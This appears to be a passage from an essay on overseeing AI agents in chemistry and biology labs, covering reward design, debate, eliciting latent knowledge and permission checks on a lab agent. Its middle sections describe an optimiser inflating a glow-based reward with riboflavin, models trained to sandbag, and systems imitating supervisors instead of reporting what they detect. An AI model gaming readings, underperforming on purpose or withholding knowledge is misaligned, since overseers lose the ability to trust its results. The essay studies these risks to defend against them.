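Whether better readings mean better results depends on what people choose to measure. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a screen of oxidants to find conditions that turn a simple starting material into an orange dye. Mixtures containing hypochlorite used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than those containing potassium permanganate. A system rewarded for using up the starting material would have chosen the wrong oxidant even though its readings were accurate. The dye signal was also misleading in the weakest mixtures, because an impurity came through the instrument at the same time as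 the dye and inflated the signal. The agent noticed that the isotope pattern didn't match the dye and reported the amounts of dye in those mixtures as upper limits.

The remaining premise, that people only need a better result, is the weakest. A yield does not show why a recipe works, and Adam's growth readings for YIL033C matched what its mistaken explanation predicted. Instruments also cannot measure whether a finding matters, since that depends on what people already know and want. A laboratory might keep improving a catalyst for years after factories stopped using the reaction, because its instruments would not detect the change.

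An instrument can also miss a danger. The light reading in the dye campaign, for example, would have missed a colourless toxic product. Deciding which dangers to test for is hardest when the substance is unfamiliar. Experimental results can therefore replace a supervisor's judgment on a narrow, well-framed question, but people still have to frame the question and interpret the answer.

### Raising the reading without the effect

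A system that learns from readings may also find a way to improve the readings without improving what they are meant to measure. In the GPT-5 study, the yield of a protein was measured by its green glow. Suppose the reagent list had included riboflavin, a vitamin that also glows green. An optimiser would soon find that adding more riboflavin made a well brighter, even if the well contained no more protein. It would not need to intend to deceive anyone, because the reward would depend only on brightness.

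A simple control well without the DNA that encodes the protein would expose this. The mixture there can't make the protein, so any glow must come from something else. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues more generally for collecting several readings, or one detailed reading such as a video. Real successes may leave a consistent pattern in such data that faked ones lack, and a single yes-or-no reading can't show that pattern. The paper describes this hope as quite speculative.

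If the control becomes part of the reward, the system may learn to satisfy that too. It seems safer to keep some checks out of the reward and where the system can't influence them, such as purifying and weighing the protein from a few wells that a person picks at random.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* gives experimental evidence of the risk. The researchers trained models to do worse than they could on mathematics, science and programming problems, then tried to restore their performance with weaker models as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone almost always raised the models' scores without improving their work. Performance recovered when the models learned first from the weak supervisor's worked answers and then from rewards, but only if they couldn't distinguish training from ordinary use. The judge in these tests was another model, which may be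 easier to fool than an instrument, but a system could also improve a badly chosen instrument reading without doing better work.

### Debate can find the decisive experiment

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose answers people can't judge directly. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides which made the better case. Burns and colleagues note that methods like this often depend on answers being easier to evaluate than to find.

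In the earlier example of an additive that doubles a reaction's yield, one system argues that the additive protects the catalyst, and the other that it removes water. They may eventually agree about everything except what would happen in carefully dried solvent. There, the additive should do almost nothing if it works by removing water, but should still help if it protects the catalyst. A chemist who couldn't have settled the original dispute can then run the reaction in dried solvent to test the two explanations.

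She can't learn from the debate how the reaction will turn out unless the two systems' data already contain the answer. But the debate helps her run one useful experiment instead of several whose results would have fit both explanations.

The two systems can also end up debating the wrong question if both overlook the same explanation, as Adam overlooked the kinase. And the chemist has to judge whether the proposed test is as decisive as both systems claim, since drying the solvent might also affect the catalyst.

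### Asking a system what it knows

A system that has run thousands of experiments may have learned to recognise a faulty detector or a contaminated sample even when the displayed readings look normal. Getting it to report these faults is an example of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues set out. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it as recovering a model's internal knowledge when people can't trust its outputs to reveal it.

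The obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions about runs that people have checked by hand. Suppose staff have analysed 1,000 samples and correctly identified which contained the product. A system that reports what it has detected in a sample will answer correctly, but so will one that has learned to predict what the staff would conclude. The two differ only when the staff would be wrong. If a contaminant mimics the product, the first system reports the contaminant and the second reports the product. Both score equally well in training, so the scores give no reason to prefer the first.

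Burns and colleagues have the same worry about weak-to-strong training. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so imitating a human supervisor may be easier for them than imitating a small model was for GPT-4. Laboratory staff could test for imitation by planting contaminated samples that look clean on the ordinary readings and seeing whether the system reports the contamination. This works for the kinds of contamination that staff have thought of.

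Elicitation methods are meant to draw out knowledge that a model withholds, by questioning it or reading its internal activity. Researchers have tested them on models with a secret trained into them and on censored models that withhold facts they learned. As *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, nobody had built these models to resist such methods, so good results may not carry over to a model that does resist. No method can recover what a system never learned. If no experiment has measured a compound's toxicity and nothing the system knows implies it, an honest system can only say that it doesn't know.

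### An agent that needed permission

People can also limit what a system does without judging everything it concludes. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, from November 2026, tested this in the oxidant screen. People prepared a plate of 28 wells and capped the number of injections into the instrument. The agent chose the order of measurements and read the spectra. In one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

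Any request that would change the state of the laboratory had to pass software checks. Of the agent's 465 calls to its software tools, the checks refused or postponed 12:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent kept repeating an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 |
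| The queue was full | 1 |

None of these refusals required any knowledge of chemistry, so the same software could hold a far more capable agent to an injection limit. For the same reason, a properly formatted request for a pointless or chemically hazardous experiment could pass the checks. The risk was small here because the agent could only measure samples that people had already prepared.

People caused the one clear breach of procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. The agent stayed within the original limit, but a limit that people can change outside the approval process offers less protection than it seems to. The team also never tried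 the emergency stop during the campaign.

The limits also affected the agent's strategy. In replays of the recorded data with smaller budgets, it typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one replay that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. Someone who sets a generous limit to be safe may therefore get a slower search.

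The agent's conclusions needed a different kind of check. Three organic chemists reviewed its identification of the dye and agreed. The team then made a sample of the dye by a published method, and the sample gave the same signals in the instrument as the agent's product. Together these are strong evidence that the agent had identified the product correctly.

The evidence for its ranking of the oxidants is more mixed. Permanganate's best well gave at least 12 times as much dye as any other oxidant's best well, a gap too large for measurement error to explain. The next three oxidants differed by about as much as the measurement uncertainty, so their order is unknown. The team ran each condition in only one well, and the separate analysis that reproduced the ranking used the same measurements, so it could not have revealed a mistake in filling a well.

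Chemists already knew this reaction and could make its product, and three of them had time to look at the evidence from 28 wells. For an unfamiliar compound, they could still make the proposed structure by another route and compare the two products, though this might take months. If an agent produced a thousand such compounds a day, the software could enforce the injection limit just as easily, but the chemists could check only a small sample of the compounds the agent claimed to have made.
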